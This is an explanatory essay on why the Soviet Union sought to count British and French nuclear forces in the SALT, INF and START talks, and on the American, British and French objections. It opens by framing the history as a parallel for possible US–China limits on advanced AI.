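# Soviet demands to count British and French nuclear forces in arms talks, and what they suggest about US–China limits on AI

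## The talks, the weapons and what it meant to count them

Between 1969 and 1987 the Soviet Union repeatedly asked the United States to take account of British and French nuclear weapons in agreements limiting American and Soviet ones. Britain and France were American allies in NATO, and their missiles could reach Soviet territory, but their arsenals were third-country forces, meaning that they belonged to states outside the two-sided talks. Moscow wanted extra weapons of its own as compensation, citing a principle it called equal security. Washington, London and Paris refused, and the dispute ran through four sets of negotiations before Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, set the demand aside in 1986–87. Russia has since revived it. A similar question could arise if the United States and China agreed to limit advanced artificial intelligence while a group of middle powers, such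 as Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada, pooled resources to build their own.

### Ceilings, launchers and warheads

In a two-sided numerical limit, each party accepts a ceiling on some kind of weapon and in return knows roughly the largest force it will face from the other. The ceilings may be equal or unequal, and may be set below existing forces, so that both sides have to cut, or above them, so that both can still grow. They bind only the two signatories, so if a third state also aims missiles at one of them, equal ceilings leave that party facing more weapons than it is allowed to own.

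The negotiators also have to agree on what the limit counts. For nuclear missiles, the main candidates were launchers and warheads. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile, and a warhead is the explosive that the missile carries. Launchers are large and fairly easy to see from a satellite, but warheads are hidden under the missile's nose. In June 1984, a member of the British Parliament asked why a government chart of the nuclear balance used launchers. A defence minister replied that many launchers could carry a variable number of warheads and that Britain could not be certain how many the Soviet ones held (Hansard, 1984).

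Counting warheads instead of launchers can reverse a comparison. *Nuclear weapons* (Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, 1986), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), listed 550 American Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 308 Soviet SS-18s with ten. The United States had more of these launchers, but the Soviet Union had more warheads on them, 3,080 to 1,650.

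When a missile carries multiple re-entry vehicles (MRV), its warheads fall in a cluster around a single target, which does more damage there and gives a defender more objects to stop. With multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRV), each warhead can go to a different target, so a missile with three warheads can threaten three cities or bases rather than one.

A ceiling on launchers restrained so little because of MIRVs. The first American–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, capped launchers but did not limit bombers. NATO (1973) found that, apart from a rule on silo size, the agreement did not significantly constrain the quality of the missiles. The Soviet Union then fitted MIRVs to its land-based missiles, and SIPRI (1985) estimated that this had at least quadrupled the number of Soviet strategic warheads since the late 1970s.

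### Four negotiations

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced that 1972 agreement, a five-year freeze at unequal levels. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618. The starting levels for missiles on submarines were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. A separate treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles. SALT II replaced the unequal levels with equal ones. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two leaders agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. A treaty followed in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

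The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) covered land-based missiles able to reach targets across Europe but not across oceans. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) replaced SALT and aimed to cut intercontinental forces. The Soviet delegation left the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and START stopped soon afterwards. Both resumed in March 1985, alongside a third set of talks on space weapons and missile defence.

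| Talks | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 – May 1972 | Five-year freeze on missile launchers; treaty limiting missile defences |
| SALT II | November 1972 – June 1979 | Treaty with equal ceilings, signed but never ratified |
| INF | November 1981 – November 1983; March 1985 – December 1987 | Treaty eliminating American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range |
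| START | 1982–83; 1985–91 | Treaty reducing strategic weapons |

Range separated the two subjects of the 1980s talks. According to the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a land-based missile was strategic if it could fly 5,500 kilometres or more, intermediate-range if it could fly between 500 and 5,500, and short-range below that. These bands did not apply to missiles on submarines, which both superpowers had treated as strategic since SALT I. Most British and French missiles were on submarines.

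### The British and French forces

Britain's strategic force in the early 1980s consisted of four submarines with 16 Polaris A-3 missiles each, 64 in all. The United States had agreed in 1962 to sell Britain the missile. Schroeder (1987) describes the warheads in *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School. Until 1982 each missile carried three MRV warheads of 200 kilotons. Britain then began to replace these with Chevaline, a front end of its own design with two MRV warheads of 40 kilotons, built to get past the missile defences around Moscow. Britain converted one submarine at a time over a period of years, so the number of British warheads depends on the date. The total fell from 192 before the conversion to 128 after it. Arkin and colleagues listed 144 at the start of 1986, when 16 missiles still carried the old warheads.

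Some accounts call Polaris A-3 a MIRV system. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a report for the PIR Center in Moscow, does so in a note on warhead totals, though elsewhere it correctly calls the missile MRV. Counting it as MIRV would imply that Britain could hit 192 separate targets, when the maximum was 64. Arkin and colleagues class Chevaline as MRV too, and they date the first MIRVed submarine missiles outside the superpowers to 1985, when France deployed them.

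In 1983 France had five submarines, each with 16 single-warhead missiles, for a total of 80. It also had 18 single-warhead S-3 missiles in silos on the Albion Plateau in the south-east. Together with Britain's 64, that makes 162, the usual figure for the two countries' missiles and the one on which Moscow later based its offers. This figure leaves out aircraft, and a broader Soviet estimate that included bombers came to 255.

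The two countries also could not have fired all 162 missiles at short notice. Arkin and colleagues estimated that Britain kept one or two of its submarines on patrol at a time and France kept three.

In April 1984 the British government told Parliament that the Soviet Union had 2,715 missiles and bombers able to deliver strategic nuclear weapons, and the United States had 1,933 (Hansard, 1984). Without the bombers, the totals were 2,340 Soviet missiles and 1,608 American ones. The 162 British and French missiles equalled about 7 per cent of the Soviet total and 10 per cent of the American. The share is smaller if warheads are counted instead. Britain and France had between 226 and 290 warheads on their missiles, depending on how far Chevaline had progressed, which was roughly 3 per cent of the 1986 American stockpile of about 8,800 for land- and submarine-based missiles.

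Both countries, however, had plans that would change this, though a count of launchers would barely reflect them. Britain had ordered the American Trident II missile to replace Polaris in the 1990s. Schroeder's estimate of 512 warheads assumes four new submarines, each with 16 missiles, and eight MIRVs on each missile. The missile could carry more, as many as fourteen by one account, but the British government had said it would load no more than eight. At most three submarines would be at sea at any one time, with up to 384 warheads available.

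France was fitting its submarines with the M-4, a missile with six MIRVs, and Schroeder gives a figure of 592 French submarine warheads by 1996. That would match a fleet of seven submarines, six with six-warhead missiles and the oldest still with single-warhead missiles.

| | Launchers, 1983 | Warheads, 1983 | Launchers, planned | Warheads, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines | 64 | 128–192 | 64 | 512 |
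| French submarines | 80 | 80 | 112 | 592 |
| French land-based missiles | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 162 | 226–290 | 194 | 1,122 |

Under these plans, launchers would increase by a fifth and warheads between four- and fivefold. The number of targets that the missiles could attack separately would rise even more, from 162 to 1,122, because the warheads on a Polaris missile could not be aimed at separate targets. The planned totals are an upper bound. France meant to have seven submarines for only a few years, with the oldest due to retire in 1997, and Arkin and colleagues did not expect the British Trident fleet to be complete before the end of the century. The last row also assumes that France would keep its S-3s, though it had not decided whether to, but leaves out a mobile land-based missile that France hoped to deploy in 1996.

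### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of 1979

The SS-20, a Soviet missile that entered service in 1977, brought about the INF talks. It travelled on a vehicle, which made it hard to find, and carried three MIRV warheads. Its range of 5,000 kilometres was enough to cover Western Europe from deep inside the Soviet Union, but just short of the range at which a missile counted as strategic. The International Institute for Strategic Studies printed 5,600 kilometres in *The Military Balance 1982-1983* (1982), which would have made the missile strategic, and had to issue a correction. By January 1983 the Soviet Union had about 340 SS-20s with some 1,020 warheads, according to *NATO Nuclear Forces* (Sloan, 1981), a briefing for the US Congress that Sloan kept up to date. Some of the missiles faced Asia.

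The SS-20 carried three warheads and replaced two older missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, which carried one each, so the apparent change in Soviet forces again depended on whether people counted missiles or warheads. In October 1979 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said that the number of medium-range delivery weapons in the European part of the Soviet Union had not grown "by even one missile" in ten years, and that the number of launchers had fallen. This could be true while the threat to Western Europe grew. A side that scraps 300 single-warhead missiles and deploys 200 SS-20s cuts its launchers by a third and doubles its warheads.

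NATO's foreign and defence ministers responded in Brussels on 12 December 1979 with what became known as the dual-track decision. NATO would deploy 572 single-warhead American missiles in Western Europe, and the United States would at the same time offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons (NATO, 1979). Pershing IIs, fast and accurate ballistic missiles with a range of about 1,800 kilometres, were to make up 108 of the missiles. The other 464 were to be ground-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that flew below the speed of sound but could reach about 2,500 kilometres. The ministers also agreed to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads from Europe.

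West Germany was to take all the Pershing IIs and 96 cruise missiles. Zadra (1989), in *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations*, lists 160 cruise missiles for Britain, 112 for Italy, and 48 each for Belgium and the Netherlands. Since one vehicle carried four cruise missiles, the 572 missiles needed only 224 launchers. The missiles in Britain were American and were not part of the British force of 64.

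Soviet commentators objected most to the Pershing II, which they called a first-strike weapon able to hit Soviet targets within five minutes of launch from West Germany. Sloan accepted that it could threaten Soviet command posts but wrote that the planned version could not reach Moscow. Time's *Meting Moscow’s Threat* also put Moscow out of its range in 1979, though more tentatively.

The communiqué presented the deployment largely as a response to the SS-20 and to the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Sloan thought this misleading. In his view, the American missiles were meant to tie the defence of Europe more closely to the American nuclear arsenal, not to destroy SS-20s. If American missiles struck the Soviet Union from German soil, the Soviet government might well retaliate against the United States itself, and it would have to consider that before attacking. The communiqué partly supports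 this view, since it also mentions a gap in the range of nuclear responses open to NATO. If Sloan was right, British and French missiles could not serve the same purpose in any number, because they were not American.

NATO proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union alone negotiate equal limits, "both in ceilings and in rights", on their land-based missiles. Britain agreed to this as a member of the alliance's military structure. France, which had left that structure in 1966, did not attend the meeting.

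## The Soviet case for counting British and French forces

Soviet leaders thought the equal limits NATO proposed in 1979 would be unequal in effect. American, British, French and Chinese missiles could all hit Soviet territory, while the United States faced hardly any nuclear weapons except Soviet ones. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, explained this grievance at length in an April 1983 interview with the West German magazine Der Spiegel. He asked why, if the West accepted that Britain and France had a right to a deterrent, it denied the Soviet Union one of exactly the same size. Troyanovsky, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, circulated the text there in *Letter dated 27 April 1983 from the Permanent Representative of the Union* (1983).

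### What made a weapon strategic

Soviet negotiators had been making versions of this argument since SALT opened in 1969. They first wanted to define a weapon as strategic if it could strike the other side's homeland, wherever it was launched from. An American bomber on a West German airfield would then count the same as a missile in North Dakota. According to Russian Life (2007), this definition would have covered the forward-based systems, chiefly short- and medium-range bombers in Europe or on aircraft carriers. Moscow saw these aircraft as a possible first-strike force. According to Zubenko, American officials doubted that the fear was sincere because they thought the aircraft could not do irreparable damage.

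In 1981 Brezhnev likened the Soviet position to the American reaction when Soviet missiles appeared in Cuba. Those missiles had alarmed Washington because of where they were, since many of them could not have reached American cities from the Soviet Union.

In the negotiations, however, Washington preferred to classify missiles by range. Agreed Statement A, a note to the 1972 agreement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of* (1972), covered land-based missiles able to fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The SALT II treaty, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, put that distance at 5,500 kilometres. Launch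 site and target made no difference under this test, so a Pershing II in West Germany would fall far below the threshold although it could hit Soviet territory.

Each government's definition of a strategic weapon suited its own interests. The Soviet definition counted American aircraft in Europe but ignored the Soviet missiles that could destroy Bonn or Paris, because those could not cross the Atlantic. The American definition left out both. Both governments departed from their definitions when a particular weapon made them inconvenient. During SALT II, as Zubenko recounts, the United States argued that the Backfire bomber was strategic because it could reach American territory if it refuelled in the air. The Soviet side replied that the Backfire was meant for regional missions in Europe and Asia.

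The dispute over range mattered less for British and French missiles than for aircraft. Schroeder presents Agreed Statement A as the American answer to the Soviet definition, but it applied only to land-based launchers. All but 18 of the British and French missiles were on submarines, and both SALT agreements would have counted those, whatever their range, if they had belonged to the United States. The agreements left them out because they belonged to Britain and France, so Moscow also had to show that allies' weapons should count toward the American total.

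### Independent forces in a common alliance

Andropov answered that Britain and France were still members of NATO and said openly where their missiles were aimed. He found it illogical that the West treated the 1979 missile decision as a mandate from the whole alliance but called the British and French missiles independent when it came to counting them. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said the same month that these missiles were part of NATO's common forces.

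The Soviets had better evidence for counting British forces than French ones. British planners apparently worked to a "Moscow criterion", which Zubenko describes as the ability to destroy Moscow, the command system around it and five to ten other major cities in retaliation. The Polaris agreement of 1962 put British submarines under NATO's supreme commander in a nuclear crisis, although no captain could fire without the prime minister's authority. The Soviet writer V. K. Sobakin, whose book *Equal Security* Schroeder examines, quoted the British foreign secretary, Francis Pym, calling Britain's deterrent "an integral part of NATO forces".

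France had left NATO's military structure, and at the time of SALT I it could barely threaten Moscow. Its first missile submarine, in service from 1971, had to sail to the Norwegian Sea to bring Moscow within range. By 1983 the French force was much more capable, and Sobakin tried to show that it, too, belonged to the alliance. He cited the French defence minister, Charles Hernu, who had said that France obeyed the alliance's rules. He also cited the Brussels Treaty of 1948, which he quoted as promising allies aid "by all means". Schroeder found that the treaty actually promises "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". That is almost as broad, so the misquotation barely weakens Sobakin's argument.

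Sobakin was more persuasive on French ambiguity. France deliberately left open whether it would use nuclear weapons to defend its neighbours, and he argued that this was meant to make an aggressor worry that France might join in. A Soviet general who took the warning seriously had to plan for French missiles, and could hardly leave them out when comparing forces. NATO had encouraged the same conclusion in its Ottawa Declaration of 1974, which recognised that the British and French forces contributed to the alliance's deterrence.

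Soviet speakers were careless with the figures. Andropov spoke of more than 400 warheads on British and French missiles, well above the 226 to 290 that Western sources support for 1983, and did not explain the number. Brezhnev and Sobakin both said France's new M-4 missile had seven warheads, when it had six. Sobakin answered the objection that the two arsenals were small by quoting a 1980 British defence paper, which described them as modest beside those of the superpowers but the losses they could inflict as colossal. Schroeder found that Sobakin's quotation differed somewhat from the original. Soviet speakers hardly needed to exaggerate, since the two forces could already attack as many as 162 separate targets.

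### Why equal totals left Moscow outnumbered

If allied missiles count, equal limits on the two superpowers cannot produce equal threats. The argument comes down to one line:

S = A < A + F + B

Suppose a treaty allows the Soviet Union and the United States equal numbers of strategic weapons but does not limit American forward-based systems or British and French weapons. The Soviet Union then faces as many American strategic weapons as it may own itself, plus every American forward-based, British and French weapon.

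Adding the 162 British and French missiles of 1983 to the Vladivostok ceiling gives a Western total of 2,562 against the Soviet Union's 2,400, a difference of about 7 per cent. According to a 1979 Senate hearing quoted by Zubenko, the United States also had an advantage of more than 500 in forward-based systems, which would take the Western total above 3,000. This may be why Soviet negotiators in the 1970s complained more about American aircraft than about British submarines.

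Moscow could close the gap through a higher Soviet ceiling or a lower American one, and neither option required Britain or France to sign. In a statement of May 1972, its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, claimed an allowance for allied submarines. The United States rejected the claim, though Henry Kissinger privately conceded in 1974 that the British and French missiles threatened the Soviet Union. Brezhnev said in 1981 that he did not want to reduce the two arsenals, only to take their existence into consideration. Sobakin likewise said they should be counted and denied that Moscow had ever meant to negotiate about them.

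However, the inequality treats NATO as a single side when counting weapons that could hit the Soviet Union, but leaves out the Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers that could hit NATO's European members. If M stands for those Soviet weapons, the full comparison is between S + M and A + F + B, and either total could be larger. In 1983 the SS-20s alone, including those facing Asia, outnumbered the British and French missiles by two to one.

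### Equal security

Soviet writers said the demand for compensation followed from a principle that Washington had already accepted. In 1961 the two governments had agreed in a joint statement on disarmament that "no state or group of states" should gain a military advantage. Their communiqué from the 1972 Moscow summit referred to "the principle of equal security". The phrase "group of states" helped the Soviet case because it suggested comparing alliances, but neither text settled whose weapons to include.

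The principle nevertheless became a standard condition in Soviet and allied statements. Brezhnev told Der Spiegel in November 1981 that the coming missile talks should turn "parity and equal security" into concrete commitments. A member of the House of Lords asked why the Foreign Office had left this passage out of its summary (Hansard, 1981). *Das Prinzip der Gleichheit und der gleichen Sicherheit* (Oeser, 1983), an article by an East German jurist, called the principle indispensable to any success in disarmament but acknowledged that it had become bitterly contested under President Reagan.

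In Schroeder's account, equal security meant more to Soviet writers than equal numbers. Once a balance existed, neither side was to upset it, and even trying to gain superiority was a breach. The balance also had to allow for differences in the two countries' situations, including how many enemies each had. To prove that a balance existed before Reagan's arms build-up, Sobakin quoted the American defence secretary Harold Brown, who had said in April 1979, "Today a strategic balance exists." The quotation helped Sobakin against Reagan but was awkward for the demand for compensation, because if rough equality between the two superpowers was already a balance, Moscow did not obviously need an extra allowance for Britain and France.

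### Arming allies to escape a limit

Moscow also worried that the allied forces would grow with American help. A treaty might limit the United States to a fixed number of launchers, but Washington could then sell missiles to an ally that had not signed. The United States would still be within its limit, but more missiles would face the Soviet Union.

When the delegations first met in Helsinki in November 1969, this was the main Soviet complaint about Britain and France. Soviet negotiators cited three precedents, which Schroeder takes from the memoirs of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. In 1957 the United States had proposed to station ballistic missiles in West Germany. It had later promoted a multilateral force, a NATO fleet that would have carried American missiles with crews from several member countries. It had also sold Polaris missiles to Britain.

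Polaris was by far the strongest of these examples because it had given another country 64 missiles of its own. The multilateral force was never created, and Zubenko argues that its purpose was to keep France and West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons while Washington retained control. Moscow could still see it as a step towards a German share in nuclear decisions, which also worried American officials in the 1960s.

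The Soviet remedy was a non-transfer clause, a promise not to give other states weapons limited by the treaty. A broader non-circumvention clause would bar either party from using other states in any way to get around the treaty. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) contained an article of each kind, and an American paper filed with it listed both for deletion.

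A non-transfer clause had a practical advantage over counting because the United States could not limit the British and French arsenals, but it could decide what to sell or share. It could even restrict what one ally told another. Zubenko reports that when the French navy asked Britain for advice on living conditions aboard missile submarines, the United States prevented Britain from answering. The burden of such a clause would have fallen mainly on Britain, which depended on American missiles and would eventually have had to replace Polaris.

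Britain's order for Trident partly confirmed the Soviet fear, since the American missiles would quadruple the number of British warheads and so increase the threat to Moscow. But the sale was only partly comparable to an American build-up, because an American president could not order a British submarine to fire.

### From strategic weapons to a European balance

Until 1980 Soviet officials generally classed the British and French forces as strategic. That year they indicated they could leave these forces out of at least the first phase of a new round of strategic talks. When negotiations on medium-range missiles began in November 1981, Soviet officials described them as part of a nuclear balance in Europe.

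Brezhnev had already explained this balance to Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor and leader of the Social Democrats, in Moscow on 30 June 1981, according to Mirow's (1981) record, *Conversation between SPD chairman Willy Brandt and the Secretary of the Central*. Brezhnev said that each side had about 1,000 nuclear delivery systems in Europe if the Western total included American forward-based systems and the British and French forces. He claimed that the West already had one and a half times as many warheads as the Soviet side, and that NATO's new missiles would raise the ratio to two to one. He made the claim of equality publicly that November in the Der Spiegel interview, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Brezhnev woos W. Germans* noted that he offered nothing new for the talks.

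This approach fixed a fault in the earlier argument by including Soviet weapons aimed at Western Europe and comparing the SS-20s with the British and French missiles. It also strengthened Moscow's objection to the American deployment. If the two sides were already equal, any new American missile would upset the balance, and Soviet missiles matching the British and French ones would need no American counterpart.

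There was a reasonable case for putting the British missiles in this category. Zubenko gives Polaris A-3 a range of 4,600 kilometres, a little less than that of the SS-20, and Britain intended its missiles for use against the Soviet Union from waters around Europe. The case was weaker if missiles were classed by where they were based as well as by range. *Frankreich Info* (1983), a bulletin of the Franco-German Institute (dfi) in Ludwigsburg, printed a French statement that France had no medium-range weapons at all. The speaker said that at most 18 French missiles could reach the Soviet Union from French soil. The rest were at sea, where the superpowers classed their own missiles as strategic.

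The two Soviet descriptions are consistent, because a weapon can be strategic to the country it threatens and still form part of a regional balance. But using both to claim compensation for the same missile would count it twice. Andropov avoided this in a December 1982 speech, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive. He proposed equal numbers of Soviet and American strategic delivery vehicles, with no allowance for British and French forces. In Europe, the Soviet Union would keep as many missiles as Britain and France had, "and not a single one more". His proposal counted each British or French missile once, but it also gave up the older claim that strategic equality with the United States alone was unfair.

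Other Soviet statements were less careful. Schroeder reports that Soviet negotiators also raised compensation in the strategic talks of 1982–83, which could have given Moscow two allowances for the same British and French missiles. Some Soviet writers called it an outright lie to describe the British and French forces as strategic, though their own government had done so a few years earlier. They cited a 1979 West German defence paper, but Schroeder found nothing in it that confirmed their claim.

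Brezhnev's argument in his conversation with Brandt had a similar problem. He defended a separate European balance, but he also argued that the new American missiles could hit the Soviet Union while the SS-20 could not reach the United States. That difference matters when comparing the two superpowers, but for a European balance the relevant fact is that the SS-20 could hit West Germany. Brandt replied that the missile's inability to reach America hardly reassured West Germans, though he accepted that the talks should consider the British and French forces.

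Schroeder concludes that Moscow placed British and French forces in whichever category was under negotiation, so that it could demand compensation in either. The timing supports this, but the subject of the talks had also changed. SALT had not covered the SS-20, and once NATO brought the missile into negotiations, Moscow had a reason to ask which Western weapons it should be compared with. The planned growth of the British and French arsenals gave Moscow another reason to press the point harder than it had in the 1970s.

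### The right to match every rival

The most serious objection to equal security is that a country able to match all its rivals together would be stronger than any one of them. Schroeder regards the principle as a claim to forces equal to those of the United States, Britain, France, China and any other nuclear adversary combined. Sobakin defended allowing the Soviet Union extra forces by citing Charles Gellner, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, who had explained that the Soviet Union had several nuclear-armed enemies and the United States did not, so the two sides might have to accept unequal numbers.

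A rule that lets each country match every force able to strike it cannot work for both superpowers. Suppose the United States has A weapons, the Soviet Union has S, and Britain and France together have B, leaving forward-based systems aside. The United States may have as many weapons as the Soviet Union, so A must be at least S. The Soviet Union may match the American, British and French forces together, so S must be at least A + B. Both conditions can hold only if B is zero, and the dispute arose because Britain and France had nuclear weapons.

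The contradiction disappears if the two sides are the Soviet Union and NATO. Equality then means that Soviet forces match American, British and French forces combined (S = A + B), which gives Moscow more weapons than the United States but no more than the alliance. Andropov made this comparison when Der Spiegel raised the charge that Moscow sought superiority. He said his proposal would leave the Soviet Union and the NATO countries with 162 medium-range missiles and 138 medium-range aircraft each in Europe, and asked how anyone could see that as seeking superiority.

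His answer depended on counting missiles rather than warheads, because Moscow could have the same number of missiles and still be well ahead in warheads. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* describes the proposal's underlying aim as keeping the existing Soviet advantage. The answer also assumed that Britain and France would fight alongside the United States. If they held back their missiles to protect their own territory, as French doctrine in particular allowed, a Soviet force large enough to match all three countries would be larger than the American force it actually faced.

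Schroeder also objects that Moscow was asking for compensation for enemies it had made through its own aggression. That may be a good reason to refuse the demand, but it does not make the missiles any less dangerous to the Soviet Union. China is a greater problem for the principle itself. It was hostile to Moscow but did not belong to NATO, so equality between the two alliances gave the Soviet Union no allowance for Chinese weapons. If Moscow claimed one, it would be entitled to more weapons than NATO, and NATO could then invoke equal security to demand its own increase.

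## The American, British and French case against counting them

When NATO decided in December 1979 to offer talks on medium-range missiles, it also agreed how to answer a demand to count British and French ones. In its decision document, which Schroeder quotes, NATO ruled out negotiating about allied weapons or compensating Moscow for them. France had no part in the document but took the same position. Washington refused because it wanted equality with the Soviet Union, Britain because it wanted to protect a force it thought too small to cut, and France because it objected to other countries negotiating about French weapons at all.

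### Washington and equal limits

The United States applied five criteria in the INF talks. Reagan (1983), in *Cold War*, listed them in a letter of 16 February to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The two superpowers would have equal rights and limits. The limits would be bilateral, "without compensation for third country systems". They would cover missiles wherever they stood, so that Moscow could not shift the threat from Europe to the Far East. They would not weaken the American contribution to NATO's conventional defence, and both sides would be able to verify them. Reagan (1983) gave a public version in Los Angeles on 31 March, calling the British and French forces independent and strategic and adding that the Soviet strategic arsenal "more than compensates for them".

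Moscow's demand was incompatible with equality between the superpowers. If Soviet forces matched American, British and French forces combined, the United States would always have fewer weapons than the Soviet Union, and the gap would equal the number Britain and France held. If the Soviet total stayed fixed, the United States would also have to give up one weapon each time Britain or France added one.

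Andropov's offer of December 1982 would have left the Soviet Union with 162 medium-range missiles in Europe and the United States with none. If all 162 were SS-20s, they would carry 486 warheads. Reagan (1983) complained on 30 March that the Soviets would keep almost 500 warheads in Europe "while we would continue to have zero". The White House had already objected to an earlier Soviet proposal to limit each side to 300 missiles and aircraft, counting British and French forces in NATO's total. Deputy Press Secretary Speakes (1982) said that this limit would preserve a Soviet monopoly in the longer-range missiles.

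Thatcher made the same numerical argument in Washington on 29 September 1983. In *Cold War*, Thatcher (1993) recalled telling American senators, and then Reagan, that counting the British force would logically deny the United States parity. She asked Reagan whether he would really cut American weapons if the French decided to build more.

These arguments assumed that the two sides to be made equal were the United States and the Soviet Union, which was the point in dispute. Moscow could reply that NATO would still have 162 missiles, though not American ones. But NATO's planners did not regard British and French missiles as interchangeable with American ones. Barton, in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, found that British officials wanted new weapons for strikes deep into Soviet territory that stopped short of all-out nuclear war, and that the British and French forces were unsuited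 to this. *Time* also pointed out that the Soviet count treated unlike weapons as equal. It equated France's land-based missiles with the SS-20, which had three times as many warheads and almost twice the range, and Britain's elderly Vulcan bombers with the Backfire.

American officials also argued that they had no authority to bargain over weapons they did not command. Lawrence Eagleburger, the under secretary of state for political affairs, argued this in the Washington Post on 8 May 1983. The US embassy reissued the article on 20 May as a press release, *Why we don't count the French and British missiles* (Eagleburger, 1983). President Carter had made the point more lightly at the Vienna summit of 1979, after Brezhnev said that other nuclear powers would have to join the next round of SALT. Carter offered to be responsible for Britain and France if Gromyko would be responsible for China,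 and Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror.

The argument that Washington had no authority over its allies' forces was a good answer to Brezhnev in 1979 but a weaker one to Andropov. Andropov (1983) wrote to Thatcher on 27 August that the Soviet Union wanted to take British forces into account "without any consequent obligations for Britain itself". He was asking Washington to accept a lower number of its own missiles, which it could do without authority over anyone else's. The better American objection was that this was too large a concession.

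Reagan claimed that the Soviet strategic arsenal already compensated for the allied forces. In launchers, at least, he was right. By the British government's count of April 1984, the Soviet Union had 782 more strategic missiles and bombers than the United States, nearly five times the 162 British and French missiles. But in the same speech Reagan proposed strategic reductions to "equal and lower levels", which would have removed the Soviet lead that provided this compensation.

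The third American concern was that the issue could divide the United States from its allies. Gerard Smith had warned President Nixon during SALT I that Moscow might like the issue for this reason. In March 1983 Reagan accused the Soviets of a propaganda campaign apparently aimed at causing such a division. A 1983 paper in the Reagan Library described the Soviet objective as stopping the American deployment altogether, and listed the comparison between the SS-20 and the British and French systems among the arguments Moscow would use.

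West Germany had the most to lose from compensation, because it would have given up American missiles to offset British and French forces that were not committed to defending it. Roy Dean, a former Foreign Office official whom Schroeder cites, wrote in 1983 that Britain had never pretended its deterrent could protect other countries, and that the allies had never accepted that it could. Britain and France would have worried that, once their missiles reduced the American allowance, the United States would have a reason to want them to own fewer.

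### London and the last resort

In her reply to Andropov on 27 September, Thatcher (1983) called British missiles "weapons of last resort", in no sense comparable to the SS-20s, and "the minimum necessary for effective deterrence". She said they amounted to less than 3 per cent of the Soviet strategic missile and bomber force, and that she found it hard to understand why they preoccupied him. In her memoirs she put the share at 2.5 per cent.

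Britain's 64 missiles equalled 2.4 per cent of the 2,715 missiles and bombers that the British government attributed to the Soviet Union in 1984. This percentage compares launchers, so Trident would hardly change it, because it would add warheads but not launchers. The percentage also depends on which Soviet weapons are included. Britain's 64 missiles equalled 18 per cent of the 351 SS-20s that Reagan counted in March 1983.

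The claim that the force was a minimum had a practical basis. Britain had only four submarines, and losing even one would have made it hard to keep another always at sea, whereas a superpower could retire several and still have a large force. This was a good reason not to reduce the British force, but not in itself a reason to leave it out of a count, since Andropov had asked for no British reductions. If the force was as negligible as Thatcher suggested, the West would have given up little by allowing for it.

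Thatcher also told Andropov that the Soviet Union itself had treated the British forces as strategic in SALT, so they had no place in talks on intermediate-range weapons. Dean cites as evidence the Soviet statement of May 1972, which listed allied missile submarines together with American ones. This partly supports her claim, but the statement's purpose was to claim compensation for the allied submarines. Schroeder reports that Britain also argued that a weapon was strategic if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, but Polaris had a shorter range than that. Britain made a stronger argument when it pointed out that both superpowers treated submarine missiles as strategic whatever their range.

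Britain kept Polaris out of the talks on intermediate-range forces because it was strategic, which raised the question of whether it belonged in START. When a member of Parliament asked about this in March 1983, Malcolm Rifkind, a Foreign Office minister, said that the British deterrent was a very small proportion of the superpowers' strategic arsenals and that START, like SALT, was bilateral (Hansard, *Strategic arms reduction talks*, 1983).

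The British government did not rule out joining talks later. Thatcher wrote to Andropov that if the American and Soviet strategic arsenals were "very substantially reduced" and Soviet defences had not changed significantly, Britain would want to review its position and consider what it could offer in light of the reduced Soviet threat. She had told Time magazine in June that in a totally different world "there may be circumstances when ours will have to be counted". The 1986 British defence white paper repeated the conditions in almost the same words as her letter. Neither text specified how large a reduction would be enough, and Britain had promised only to review its position.

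The number of warheads Britain needed depended on Soviet missile defences. Sixteen missiles on one submarine might be enough to threaten Moscow if most of the warheads got through, but not if the Soviet Union could stop most of them. Britain had already developed Chevaline for this reason. In its 1987 white paper, the government suggested that better Soviet defences could justify more warheads. A treaty that cut offensive missiles but did not limit defences might therefore have led Britain to increase its force.

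### Paris and the empty chair

France boycotted the disarmament committee in Geneva in the 1960s in protest at the superpowers' domination of the process. François Mitterrand, president from 1981, had similar objections to the missile talks, which he explained to the West German parliament on 20 January 1983. According to the French text circulated by the United Nations, he said that the decision to use French nuclear weapons rested with the president of the Republic alone, which made an aggressor less certain what would follow an attack and so strengthened deterrence. For that reason, he said, the two "over-armed" powers could not take French forces into account at Geneva.

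Sobakin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Soviet generals no doubt had to plan for French missiles, but that did not oblige another country to accept fewer missiles, and France had made no agreement with Moscow that could require such an adjustment.

Mitterrand did not want French missiles to replace American ones either. In English extracts from the same speech, published by the United Nations (1983), he said that the balance of forces kept the peace and that whole regions of Europe must not lack a means of countering nuclear weapons. West Germany, where he was speaking, was such a region. Schroeder reports that France supported the American deployment because it tied the defence of Europe to the main American arsenal.

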